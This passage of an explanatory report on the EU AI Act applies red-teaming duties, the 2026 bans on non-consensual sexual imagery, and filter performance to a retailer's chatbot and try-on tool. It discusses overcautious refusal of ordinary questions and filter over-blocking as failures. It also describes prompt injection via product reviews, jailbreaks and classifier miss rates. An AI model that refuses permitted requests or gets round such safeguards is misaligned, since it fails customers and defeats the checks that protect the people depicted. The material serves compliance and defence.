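| It promises a refund against shop policy | Long conversations with insistent customers | Under 1% |
| It obeys an instruction in a product review | Harmless test instructions in a copy of the catalogue | No unauthorised action |
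| It helps with something plainly illegal | Requests unrelated to clothes, in every language the shop serves | Under 1%, and none that is serious |
| It refuses ordinary questions | Real questions, including about underwear and swimwear | Under 2% |

The last row is easy to forget. An assistant that refuses everything would pass all the other tests.

Next, the retailer makes a copy of the complete product, with the same instructions, filters, tools and model version, but with invented customers and orders. Before testing, it should check the developer's terms, because some prohibit attempts to get around safeguards without permission. Software can then send the prepared requests. It should send each one several times, because a model may refuse a request four times and comply the fifth.

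A clean result proves less than it seems to. If *n* independent attempts produce no failure, the true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about

3 ÷ n

With 300 attempts, that is 1%. If 2,000 people a month tried the same thing, up to about 20 might succeed. For a failure as serious as revealing someone's address, it makes more sense to remove the possibility than to run thousands more tests. The order system can check who is logged in and give the model only that person's data.

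The formula also works only if real attempts resemble the test ones, and attackers will try other things. So people who didn't build the assistant should spend a few days trying to break it by whatever means they like. Someone from customer service is a good choice, because they know what customers try. An outside specialist is easier to justify for the try-on function, which could do much more harm.

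The retailer then fixes the failures it found and runs all the tests again, since a change that stops one failure often causes another. It keeps a record of the version tested, the requests, the results and the repairs. It should repeat the tests whenever it changes the instructions, adds a tool or moves to a new version of the model. It should also add a test for every failure that customers report. Testing a simple assistant might take a small team a week or two the first time and far less after that.

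*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) points to two of the best known of several voluntary standards that can help. NIST AI 600-1, the generative AI profile from the US standards agency NIST, recommends red-teaming against prompt injection and other attacks, and warns that tests before release may not match the conditions in which people use the product. ISO/IEC 42001, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers how a company organises its management of AI. It is useful for deciding who is responsible for testing, but it doesn't explain how to attack a chatbot.

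The closest fit for the retailer is probably the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a software security non-profit, because it covers testing the model, the application around it and its behaviour in use separately. Following any of these does not create a presumption that the retailer complies with the AI Act, but it gives the retailer something to show an authority that asks how it knew its safeguards worked.

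### Who should do the testing?

Lawmakers considered requiring much more of developers. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed duties for providers of all "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models. Providers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks through design, testing and analysis, and to involve independent experts. France, Germany and Italy objected that autumn and preferred codes of conduct. Under the final compromise, every developer must document its model unless the open-source exemption applies, but only developers of models with systemic risk must adversarially test theirs. Parliament's text would have required the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model to test it for risks.

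Teichmann argues that duties should be divided along the chain according to who controls the relevant part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who benefits, and who can prevent the harm. Developers control the training and have the experts and computers for extensive testing, while companies further down the chain know their customers and the setting. A small firm that fine-tunes an open model for a niche use could hardly retrain it to fix basic faults, so Teichmann suggests that the firm document the model's limits and test the narrower use.

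Teichmann presents these principles largely as an explanation of the Act, but overstates what the Act requires. Teichmann says Article 53 requires risk mitigation before release, when it actually requires documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The Act doesn't require the retailer to test its assistant, but three of the four principles imply that it should, because it chose the assistant's instructions and tools, can easily foresee that people will try to obtain false refunds, and makes money from the sales.

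Smaller companies' objections are strongest on the fourth principle, capability. Testing costs money, and a shop with ten employees has no security researchers. A company that reaches a model through an API can't examine the weights or test a version that doesn't refuse requests. The legislature has been sympathetic to such concerns, for instance when it relaxed the AI literacy duty. A general duty to red-team every chatbot would also be wasteful, since thousands of shops would pay to find the same faults in the same few models.

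A retailer that can't see the model's weights can still test its assistant by typing into the chat window. Customers who misuse the assistant also do so through the chat window, without seeing the weights. The cost of testing depends on what the product can do, and a shop that can't afford to test an assistant that controls refunds can leave that feature out.

It seems best for the developer to test what all its customers share and tell them what it found, and for each company to test what it has added. A sensible company would test its own additions without a new law. The developer's part does need one, because the Act now entitles the new provider of a repurposed high-risk system to be told about "known limitations and failure modes", but gives the provider of an ordinary chatbot no equally explicit right. Teichmann proposes standard model documentation that includes known failures, and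 recommended contract terms under which developers would warn their customers about newly discovered risks.

The Commission could partly achieve this without asking Parliament and the Council to amend the Act. Article 53(6) allows it to amend Annex XII by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, in light of technological developments. If the annex also required a summary of the model's test results and known weaknesses, the retailer would not have to rediscover them.

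## Does the Act require input and output filters?

No article of the AI Act requires the provider or deployer of an ordinary chatbot to filter what users type or what the model answers. Since 2 December 2026, however, a company whose product could foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people who have not consented, has needed working safeguards to avoid a ban. Filters are an obvious choice, but the Act does not prescribe them.

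Filters might be part of how a company meets the rules for models with systemic risk or for high-risk systems, but neither set of rules covers a clothes shop's AI assistant. Seck and Maier pointed out in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (2026) that the Act set no hard limits on sexual deepfakes beyond the duty to label deepfakes, which doesn't stop anyone from making one. Under the voluntary Code of Practice, developers of the most advanced models had to consider the risk but could decide for themselves whether to assess and reduce it.

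The European Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment did not change the list of banned practices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, several political groups in the European Parliament and several national governments proposed adding to it. They did so soon after Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced large numbers of sexualised pictures of women and girls.

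### What the bans cover

The ban in Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of an identifiable person in sexually explicit activities. It applies unless that person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that particular use of AI.

Article 5(1)(bb) covers child sexual abuse material, including material that shows no real child. Consent is irrelevant. The only exception is where national law provides a "without right" defence. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) explains that member states can use this defence for material with a medical, scientific or similar purpose.

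Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts among the intimate parts. "Realistic" refers to the person, not the scene, so a believable nude of a colleague standing on the moon is realistic, but a cartoon of the colleague isn't. Under Article 5(1b), an edit doesn't count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the intimate parts nor changes the nature of the sexual activity, so the ban doesn't cover brightening an existing nude photograph.

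The retailer's chat assistant is probably outside both bans because it only writes text. "Similar material" in the first ban most naturally means other realistic depictions, and the directive behind the second mainly concerns visual material. The assistant's position would change if the retailer let it generate pictures.

### When a provider breaks the ban

Article 5(1a) narrows both bans considerably. A provider breaks them if its system is intended to produce the banned material, as with an app advertised for undressing people. An app for intimate pictures of consenting adults can be lawful, but the legislature expects its provider to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

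For every other product, the test is in Article 5(1a)(a)(ii). The provider breaks the ban if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no "significant technical modification". A product that can't generate such images needs no safeguards against them.

Whether the outcome is foreseeable depends on the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and user-facing functions. A program that redraws the clothes on a photographed body is similar to one that removes them, so the retailer could hardly argue that the outcome was unforeseeable.

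"Reproducible" has no definition in the Act. It presumably excludes a freak result that nobody can obtain again. But image models work partly at random, and users can press the button as often as the product allows. Suppose a certain photograph leads to a nude picture in 3% of attempts. The chance of at least one such picture in 100 independent attempts is

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%

An authority could reasonably call that reproducible. If the retailer allowed only five attempts a day, the chance on any one day would fall to about 14%, which is still far too high.

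A user who rewords a request or crops a photograph hasn't modified the system, so the provider has to account for these tricks. Someone who retrains the model on thousands of pornographic pictures has very likely made a "significant technical modification". The Act doesn't settle whether the same is true of a user who attaches a small ready-made set of extra parameters, often called a LoRA, which can be downloaded and added to an open model in minutes. This may not qualify if "significant" refers to the effort involved, but it certainly does if the word refers to the change in what the system does. The question hardly affects the retailer, whose customers can't modify the model.

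### Which safeguards are enough?

The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, taking into account reasonably foreseeable misuse. Under recital 12, which is a little softer, safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. An occasional failure therefore doesn't necessarily put a provider in breach. A court could be stricter, since only the article is binding, but the word "reliably" doesn't require safeguards to work every time.

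The same recital gives examples of safeguards. The table applies them to the try-on function.

| Example in recital 12 | What it could mean here | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | Removing sexual images from the training data | Model developer; the retailer for its own fine-tuning data |
| Refusal training | Training the model to reject requests to undress someone | Mainly the model developer |
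| Safe prompt design and output controls | Fixed instructions that customers can't edit | Retailer |
| Runtime prompt guardrails | Checking each request before the model processes it | Either |
| Content classification and filtering | Checking the uploaded photograph and the finished picture for nudity | Either |
| Usage restrictions | Allowing only items from the catalogue, with a daily limit | Retailer |
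| Abuse detection | Noticing an account that uploads dozens of different people | Either |
| Notice and action | Letting people report a picture and acting on the report | Retailer |

None of these examples is compulsory. The recital lists them only as measures that safeguards "could include", so a provider that prevents the images some other way complies with the ban.

The article requires technical measures as well as other safeguards, so terms of use that forbid nude pictures are not enough. Because the legislature measures adequacy against the state of the art, a provider that omits a safeguard most comparable services have will need a good explanation. A try-on function with no check on its finished pictures would be hard to defend unless its design made nudity practically impossible.

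Safeguards that the developer built into the model or its API should count too, because the test applies to the whole system. The retailer still has to show that these safeguards work in its own product.

### Correcting misuse

Even a system that prevents most abuse must also have safeguards to correct "observed or reported misuse". If a woman writes to the retailer that somebody has used the try-on function to undress her, the retailer has to find out how the user got round the filter and close the gap if it reasonably can.

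The article sets no deadline and doesn't specify how people should be able to report misuse. In recital 12, the European Union suggests that a provider that controls its product through a website could track and report misuse, within the limits of data protection law. Corrective measures need only be reasonable for the system and the way the provider distributes it. The retailer can change its own website within hours, but the publisher of a downloadable program can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

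This requirement fits awkwardly into a ban on placing a system on the market or putting it into service, because both happen before any misuse does. The best reading is probably that a system must come with a real means of correction from the outset, such as staff who read reports and can block accounts or change the filter. If a provider ignored report after report, that would be good evidence that it never had such a means.

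### The deployer's much narrower ban

A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the banned material. This applies whether it chooses a tool without safeguards, gets round good ones or misuses an ordinary editor. A deployer may use a badly guarded system for other purposes. For example, a travel agency that retouches beach landscapes with a badly guarded image editor doesn't break the ban, even if the editor's provider does. A deployer that generates a banned picture by accident doesn't break it either.

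Most people who would misuse a try-on function aren't deployers under the Act, because it exempts personal, non-professional use. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, an article for a Swedish digital-rights foundation, describes digitally undressing someone in a picture on a home computer as a direct breach of Article 5. That seems wrong for purely private use. Alexandersson more plausibly adds that national criminal law usually handles such cases.

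Criminal law also has gaps. An EU directive on violence against women will make sexual deepfakes a crime throughout the Union from 2027, but the offence that Seck and Maier quote requires someone to make the material and then make it accessible to the public. Someone who turns a colleague's picture into a nude image and keeps it private may therefore break neither the AI Act nor the law that implements the directive. The victim's protection then depends largely on the provider's safeguards.

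### The try-on function

The conditions in recital 12 are met if no intimate parts are exposed or if there is explicit consent. Whether the retailer's try-on function meets them depends partly on what the shop sells.

The ban does not cover pictures of people in coats. It usually does not cover pictures of people in bikinis either, even if a customer uploads a colleague's photograph without asking, because the resulting picture normally shows no intimate parts. Seck and Maier regard this as a weakness of the ban, since many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis and could still do great harm. The colleague may have remedies under data protection law or national rules on the use of a person's image.

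A thong or a sheer bra is different because the legislature's list includes exposed buttocks and nipples. For these items, the retailer needs the explicit consent of the person in the picture, and it can't tell from an upload whether that person is the customer. A customer could falsely tick a box marked "this is me". The retailer could compare the upload with a live selfie, but it would then be collecting facial data. It would be much simpler to show these items only on computer-generated models who don't resemble anyone real.

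The retailer must also prepare for misuse of the harmless part of the catalogue. Its best safeguard may be to have no text box, because customers who can only upload a photograph and choose a garment have far fewer ways to ask for something else. The retailer could also check uploads for nudity, reject photographs of children when the garment is swimwear or underwear, and check each finished picture before the customer sees it.

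If the retailer instead puts another firm's try-on tool on its website, unchanged and under that firm's brand, the retailer is only a deployer. The table compares the two positions under the ban on images of adults.

| What happens | The retailer built the function | The retailer uses a bought tool |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can easily undress other people's photographs, and there are no safeguards | Breach | No breach by the retailer; the tool's provider is in breach |
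| One customer gets round good safeguards, and the gap is soon closed | Probably no breach | No breach |
| The retailer ignores repeated reports of such pictures | Probably a breach | Probably no breach |
| The retailer makes nude pictures of a real model without consent | Breach | Breach |

In the third row, the shop knows that customers are using the tool it bought to digitally undress people, but it still uses the tool to sell clothes, so the purpose test seems to protect it. An authority might argue that a shop which keeps the tool because the abuse attracts visitors has adopted that purpose, but this would be hard to prove. The shop would still be unwise to rely on the AI Act's purpose test, because data protection law has no such test. It should pass the reports on to the tool's provider and switch the tool off until the provider has fixed it.

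If the retailer removed the supplier's nudity filter and offered the modified tool under its own name, it would be a provider and would probably lose the lighter treatment that deployers get.

### Open weights and models

The bans apply to AI systems, so a developer that publishes only the weights of an image model doesn't clearly fall under them. A company that downloads those weights and builds a virtual try-on feature does fall under them. It is also responsible for the model's behaviour, because the model's training and capabilities count in deciding whether a system is banned. The bans therefore affect developers that publish only weights mostly through their customers, who now have a reason to choose a model with safeguards.

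The bans have no open-source exemption. The legislature mentions open-source releases in recital 12 only as a factor in deciding which corrections are reasonable, so it clearly expected the bans to cover some of these releases. An image model that its developer publishes with a ready-to-run interface is probably a system.

Alexandersson considers it uncertain whether sharing weights is covered, but describes uploading a LoRA made for undressing people as illegal. The first view seems more accurate, because a LoRA can't produce anything without a base model and an interface. But if someone publishes it with software and instructions for undressing people, a court might well treat the package as a system with a banned purpose.

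Websites that only link to such tools are another gap, because a site's owner doesn't supply an AI system merely by linking to one. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found live manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women. For 22 members, they found pages that linked to AI generation tools next to the member's biography or portrait. They want the rules to cover these gateway sites and the misuse of open-weight models, which the present text doesn't clearly do.

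### Systems already on the market

If the retailer launched its try-on function in June 2026, it might argue that it did nothing unlawful because it placed the system on the market before the ban began. The legislature's explanations in recitals 38 and 39 offer little support for this argument. They describe grace periods for machine-readable marking and for high-risk systems, but none for the bans.

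The argument would also allow the provider of every undressing app launched before December to go on offering it, which would be absurd. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, a press release of 2 December 2026, does not distinguish between old and new systems. An authority would presumably treat a website that keeps offering the function to new customers as still supplying it. The literal argument has some basis, because the Act defines placing on the market as the first supply of a system, but a retailer has little to gain from testing it in court.

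### The objections and the final text

Much of the criticism dates from spring 2026, when Parliament and the Council were still negotiating. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), writing for the human-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, supported a ban in *Addition to the AI Act* but warned against making providers liable for every conceivable misuse, because nobody can guarantee that users won't get round a safeguard. They wanted to exempt systems whose safeguards users could bypass only with considerable effort. They also argued that if a third party removes a model's safeguards, the ban should apply to the third party's new system.

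The final text largely follows them, but it refers to technical modification where they referred to effort. This matters for jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get round a model's safeguards. Somebody may spend a week finding the right wording without modifying anything. Once that wording circulates on a forum, the next user can copy it in ten seconds, and the provider can foresee the misuse.

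On consent, the Act gives the precise definition that Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann asked for, but it doesn't impose a general duty to obtain consent before AI edits any picture of a real person. Such a duty would have applied each time someone used the try-on function to see how a coat looks. The legislature expects only systems intended for intimate material to have a means of collecting consent. This also limits the danger, raised by Seck and Maier, that identity checks could expose sex workers and other vulnerable people. However, the Act doesn't specify how to verify consent where it is necessary.

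Seck and Maier complained mainly that the drafts didn't explain which safeguards would suffice. They wanted providers to describe how their safeguards work and how effective they should be, in enough detail for independent experts to test the claims. The legislature answered with the list and the adequacy test in recital 12. The word "demonstrably" implies that a provider needs evidence but doesn't have to publish it, and neither the article nor the recital specifies a failure rate.

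This vagueness lends some support to Alexandersson's warning that companies will block too much for fear of enormous fines. The legislature replies in recital 14 that the bans are closely tailored and require only reasonable measures. That is a fair description of the text, but companies still have an incentive to block too much. A shop runs no risk under Article 5 by refusing every photograph of a woman in a swimsuit, but it may have to explain itself if it lets one through by mistake.

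Companies had to choose their safeguards without final official guidance on the new bans. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on banned practices don't cover them. The Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans only on the day the bans took effect, and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

### Fraud, self-harm and other harms

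The wording of the new bans is also the best argument against a wider duty to filter. When the legislature wanted providers to guard against misuse by others, it wrote an explicit test for safeguards and applied it to two kinds of material. It didn't extend that test to fraud, self-harm, weapons or hate speech.

The two older bans that come closest are Article 5(1)(a), on systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b), on systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts somebody's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, but the provider need not have intended the distortion. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment.

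A companion chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking by deepening their despair could plausibly fall under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. Its provider would then have a strong legal reason to build in safeguards, quite possibly including filters. By contrast, if a customer tells the retailer's assistant that they want to hurt themselves and it replies with a size chart, the reply is dreadful but doesn't exploit the customer. The retailer should still have the assistant suggest a helpline.

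Fraud by users fits the older bans even less well. If a customer gets the assistant to write a fake message from a bank, the customer later deceives the victim, and the assistant has not manipulated anyone. The assistant could itself use a deceptive technique, such as falsely claiming that only two coats are left. But buying an unneeded coat is hardly the significant harm that the ban requires, so this is a matter for consumer law.

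## How well do filters work, and what would count as adequate?

The best filters stop most, but not all, misuse and block very few innocent requests. The free filters that a small company can download are much less accurate. The Act sets no minimum standard for how well a filter must work. A company that relies on filters to comply with the ban on abusive sexual images therefore needs evidence of how well they work in its own product.

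### What happens to a request

A chatbot or image function can have up to five layers of safeguards. The retailer controls some of them, and the model's developer controls the rest.

The model first receives the retailer's standing instructions. These add almost no delay, and the only expense is processing a few hundred extra words per request. But they work only when the model follows them, and it doesn't always. They are good for keeping ordinary customers on the subject but won't reliably stop someone determined to get around them.

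An input classifier is a separate model, usually a small one, that checks the request before the main model answers. It scores how likely the request is to be abusive, and the software blocks any request above a set score. *AprielGuard* (2025), a comparison of open filters, describes one from Meta with 86 million parameters that detects jailbreaks and instructions planted in the input. Larger filters need more computing. On the same text, a filter with 8 billion parameters takes about 11% as much computing as the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, and one with 0.6 billion takes under 1%. The customer waits for the check unless it runs while the main model starts its answer. Because an input classifier can't take the answer into account, it misses abusive requests that look harmless and also blocks some harmless requests that look abusive.

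The main model may then refuse the request because its developer trained it to. This costs the retailer nothing extra and adds no delay, and the model can consider the whole conversation. However, the retailer can't adjust these refusals directly through an API, and fine-tuning can weaken them.

An output classifier checks what the model has produced. For the try-on function this is probably the most valuable layer, because a nude picture is recognisable however the customer obtained it. The check can start only when the picture is finished, so the customer waits slightly longer and the retailer pays to generate pictures that are then blocked. With text, a company can hold back the whole answer until it has been checked, or check it in pieces as the model writes. A classifier that is given only the answer, without the question, can miss its meaning. For example, "Yes, that amount is enough"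 is harmless in reply to a question about fabric, but not in reply to one about poison.

Account-level abuse detection monitors an account's requests over time. If one account uploads photographs of 40 different women in an evening, the software can suspend the account or alert an employee. Ordinary customers notice no delay, but the retailer needs staff to review the alerts and must store records, which data protection law limits. This layer usually takes effect only after some abuse has succeeded, and it works badly if people can use the function without logging in.

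### Where to set the threshold

A classifier blocks requests that score above a threshold, which someone has to choose. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more innocent requests. Catching more abuse while blocking fewer innocent requests requires a better classifier.

The choice is harder because abuse is rare. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of them abusive, and its filter catches 95% of those.

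| | Filter wrongly blocks 1% | Filter wrongly blocks 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive requests stopped | 950 | 950 |
| Abusive requests missed | 50 | 50 |
| Innocent requests blocked | about 100,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 0.9% | 9% |

The last row comes from dividing the abusive requests stopped by all the requests blocked:

950 ÷ (950 + 100,000) ≈ 0.9%

If about one request in 10,000 is abusive, a filter that catches 95% of abuse and wrongly blocks 1% of innocent requests will be mistaken in more than 99% of its blocks. If the retailer had 10,000 requests a day at that rate, it would receive about one abusive request a day and turn away about 100 innocent customers.

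It is therefore often better to treat a flag as a reason to check again than as a reason to refuse. In Anthropic's system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, a cheap classifier screens everything, and a better one checks only what the first has flagged. The researchers set the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks, which meant passing on about 10% of traffic. The cheap classifier cost about a third as much to run as the better one. Relative to running the better one on everything, the cost is therefore roughly

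0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43

Using two filters in a row, either of which can block a request, catches more abuse but also blocks more innocent requests. If each filter misses 5% of abuse and wrongly blocks 1% of innocent requests, and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair misses 0.25% of abuse and wrongly blocks about 2% of innocent requests. In practice, similar filters tend to miss the same things, so the gain is smaller, while the extra wrong blocks may remain. A second filter helps most if it works differently from the first, for example by checking the finished picture for nudity after the first has checked the text of the request.

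### What a large developer has achieved

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its filters meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version had separate classifiers for input and output. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. That is only about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase in refusals could plausibly have been from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

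Cunningham and colleagues later found weaknesses that arose because each classifier saw only part of the exchange. They replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks the answer together with the question, and then built the two-stage version, which takes less computation. For each system, they paid people to look for attacks. They counted a weakness as high-risk if it let an attacker get answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

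| System | Attack attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |

The rate halved, but the counts are small, with only two weaknesses in the second row, so chance alone could easily explain the difference. Experts working outside the reward programme also found attacks on the two-stage version that worked across the whole set of questions, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

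In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a small calculation on the main model's internal activity while it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses activity the model has already produced. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier, which worked better than either alone because they detected different signs of abuse. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. When the researchers ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything, it flagged 0.05% of that traffic.

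Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system needs less than a fortieth of the computing used by their single-classifier version, which itself needed about 50% more than the original pair. If the 23.7% from 2025 is the right baseline for the original pair, the filters now add only about 1% to the computing needed to run the model.

These results are impressive, but they don't transfer easily to a clothes shop. Few innocent conversations come close to the subject of nerve agents, so a filter can more easily avoid blocking them by mistake. A nudity filter in a shop that sells bikinis has to distinguish between pictures that are much more alike.

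### Filters anyone can download

The retailer can also run its own filter. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety evaluation, lists downloadable filters with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters, the newest from 2026. Most have fixed categories of harm, but a few let the retailer define its own. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard goes furthest, since it has no default policy and the user has to write one. That suits a retailer with an unusual rule, such as never showing swimwear on a child's photograph, but the model reasons before it answers, so it is slower than a simple classifier.

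*Safety-Flag* (2026) compared four downloadable filters on the same test questions. The last row gives the average for general-purpose language models that did the same job.

| Filter | Innocent items wrongly flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| General-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% |

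The first three rows show the threshold trade-off, because each filter catches more than the one above it but also wrongly flags more. Aegis does worse than WildGuard on both measures, so a company can also pick a worse filter. The last row suggests that a retailer that tried to save effort by asking an ordinary chatbot model to judge each request would wrongly flag about a third of the innocent items, though newer models or better instructions might do better.

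Some of the filters had been trained on data from the same benchmarks, which probably inflated their scores. But questions about coat sizes should be easier to recognise as harmless than typical benchmark questions, so the retailer would probably see fewer wrong blocks than the table suggests. It can easily check by running a filter on a month of old chats and counting the harmless messages the filter would have blocked.

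Newer filters that catch similar amounts of abuse can differ a lot in how often they wrongly flag harmless content. *Exstill* (2026), by the developer of two of the filters it compares, reports that one of them, Polyglot-DC2-Guard, came within a point of the strongest competitor, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, on a standard score for detecting harm. In a test of over-flagging, it flagged 9.8% of prompts, less than half Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B's rate. A developer has an incentive to choose tests that favour its own product, but the comparison still shows why a detection score alone is a poor basis for choosing a filter.

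### Languages other than English

The EU has 24 official languages, and little published evidence shows how filters perform in most of them. *Exstill* tested five languages besides English, and the gap between the two leading filters also stayed within a point in those languages. That small gap doesn't show how well either filter would work in Latvian or Maltese.

Some filters are meant only for English. A table in *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lists two of Meta's tools, LlamaFirewall and PromptGuard 2, as English-only and OpenAI's moderation service as having limited language support. The table comes from a competitor and isn't wholly reliable. It shows PromptGuard 2 as having no defence against manipulation, although *AprielGuard* describes detecting manipulation as PromptGuard 2's purpose.

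A filter can also fail in every language if the harm is outside its categories. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested ShieldGemma-27B on prompts asking for misinformation, and the filter flagged only 6% in English and 4% in French. A retailer should therefore first check which harms a filter covers, then test it with real questions in each language its shop serves.

### Filters for pictures

Filters that handle pictures vary even more. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tested filters for text, images, audio and video. Three Qwen-Omni models scored 12, 72 and 89 out of 100 for reliability, with larger models scoring higher. On one set of image questions, most of the filters judged at least 88% correctly, but two got only 7% right. The paper also found that filters over-react to superficial wording, such as "breast", "nude" and "strip", which in a clothes shop may describe a pocket, a colour and a pattern.

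Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, reports that commercial image tools such as OpenAI's and Google's block requests to show a person naked, but that people can get round these blocks.

How a company defines the harm matters as much as how accurately its filter detects it. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports tests by *The Guardian* in which chatbots from OpenAI, Google and xAI removed headscarves from simulated portraits, while some requests to remove dresses were refused. The new ban probably doesn't cover removing a headscarf, because hair isn't an intimate part, but the picture could still humiliate the woman it shows. A hat shop should check whether its try-on function removes customers' headscarves without being asked.

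### What evidence could meet the legal test?

The terms "state-of-the-art", "demonstrably" and "sufficiently reduce" in the amendment's recital 12 each suggest a kind of evidence.

The same recital requires safeguards to be reasonable for the specific system, so the state of the art can't mean that every company must match Anthropic's filters. It makes more sense for the retailer to compare its filters with those of other try-on functions and with filters it could buy or download. The standard also rises over time. In about a year, Anthropic greatly reduced both the cost of its filters and the number of innocent requests they flagged, and a company can hardly call a safeguard too expensive once its cost has fallen sharply. The retailer should therefore repeat the comparison every year or so and record why it kept or replaced its filters.

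A safeguard works "demonstrably" only if somebody could check the evidence. Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz tested ten websites that offer to undress people in photographs (Mantzarlis, 2026, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*). The sites mainly relied on checkboxes and pop-ups asking users to confirm that they had consent. To avoid harming anyone, the testers uploaded a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist. No site rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude picture for free.

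This is strong evidence that the sites don't block nudity, but it doesn't prove that they would undress a real person without consent, which is what the ban concerns. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either full insight into how such sites process uploads or legal protection to test them with real photographs donated for the purpose. Seck and Maier had asked for safeguards that outside experts could verify, and the audit shows that outsiders can establish little without help from the provider or the law.

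The retailer has a much easier task, because it can test its own product with the safeguards on and off. Suppose testers make 200 attempts to get a nude picture, using only images of invented adults. With the safeguards off, 120 attempts succeed. With them on, two do, so the success rate falls from 60% to 1%. With only 200 attempts, though, the true rate with safeguards on could still be as high as 3% to 4%.

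Whether this reduction is "sufficient" also depends on the other safeguards. The retailer's case is much stronger if it limits daily attempts, checks for suspicious accounts and has staff fix the two failures. The recital refers to the likelihood "in each specific case", so a filter's score on a public benchmark can support the argument but not settle it. The retailer should also record how many ordinary try-ons the filter wrongly blocks, which helps to show that a stricter threshold would have significantly disrupted ordinary use.

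No official European standard defines what makes a filter adequate. In recital 2 of the amendment, the European Union describes the delayed standards as technical solutions for high-risk systems, so they wouldn't directly cover a try-on function even if they were ready. The voluntary guides to testing and managing AI help a company organise its evidence, but they don't specify how much abuse a filter must catch.

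### Can a small company rely on the developer's filters?

The developer's filters count towards the retailer's safeguards if they work in the retailer's product, and using them often makes sense. A developer sees far more attacks than a retailer does. Only a company that runs the model itself can use probes on the model's internal activity, so a retailer that reaches the model through an API can't build that kind of filter.

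But a developer's best filters, such as Anthropic's classifiers for weapons, may not cover the retailer's risks, and the developer may change its filters without telling anyone. A retailer that downloads an open-weight image model and runs it on its own servers has only the refusals the developer trained into the model, plus any separate filter it installs.

The retailer should ask the developer in writing which filters apply to its account and whether it will be told when they change. It should then run its tests once with only the developer's safeguards and once with its own added. If the developer's safeguards stop 195 of 200 attempts, the retailer's check on finished pictures has to catch only the remaining five. If they stop 40, the retailer's own filter has to catch the other 160 and should get most of the budget.

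### The cost of blocking too much

Filters can block lawful and valuable material. The ban allows artistic nudes of people nobody can identify, partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, and medical images such as mammograms. A nudity filter can't reliably tell these from banned pictures, because consent isn't visible in an image. Seck and Maier therefore urged lawmakers to be realistic about what lawful users would lose under restrictions.

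In recital 14, the European Union accepts that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, both protected by its Charter of Fundamental Rights, but considers this justified. The Charter binds EU institutions and national authorities more directly than it binds the retailer, which may normally decide not to generate nude pictures at all. But an authority that demanded an extremely low threshold from every provider would have to consider the lawful expression this would suppress.

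The right balance depends on the product. If the try-on function wrongly rejects 100 photographs to stop one image that undresses someone, that is probably worthwhile, because the victim could suffer lasting harm and the other customers lose very little. The same ratio would be hard to defend in a general-purpose chatbot that people ask about contraception, sexual abuse or breast cancer. The people who most need an answer would be among the most likely to be refused, and few of them would complain.

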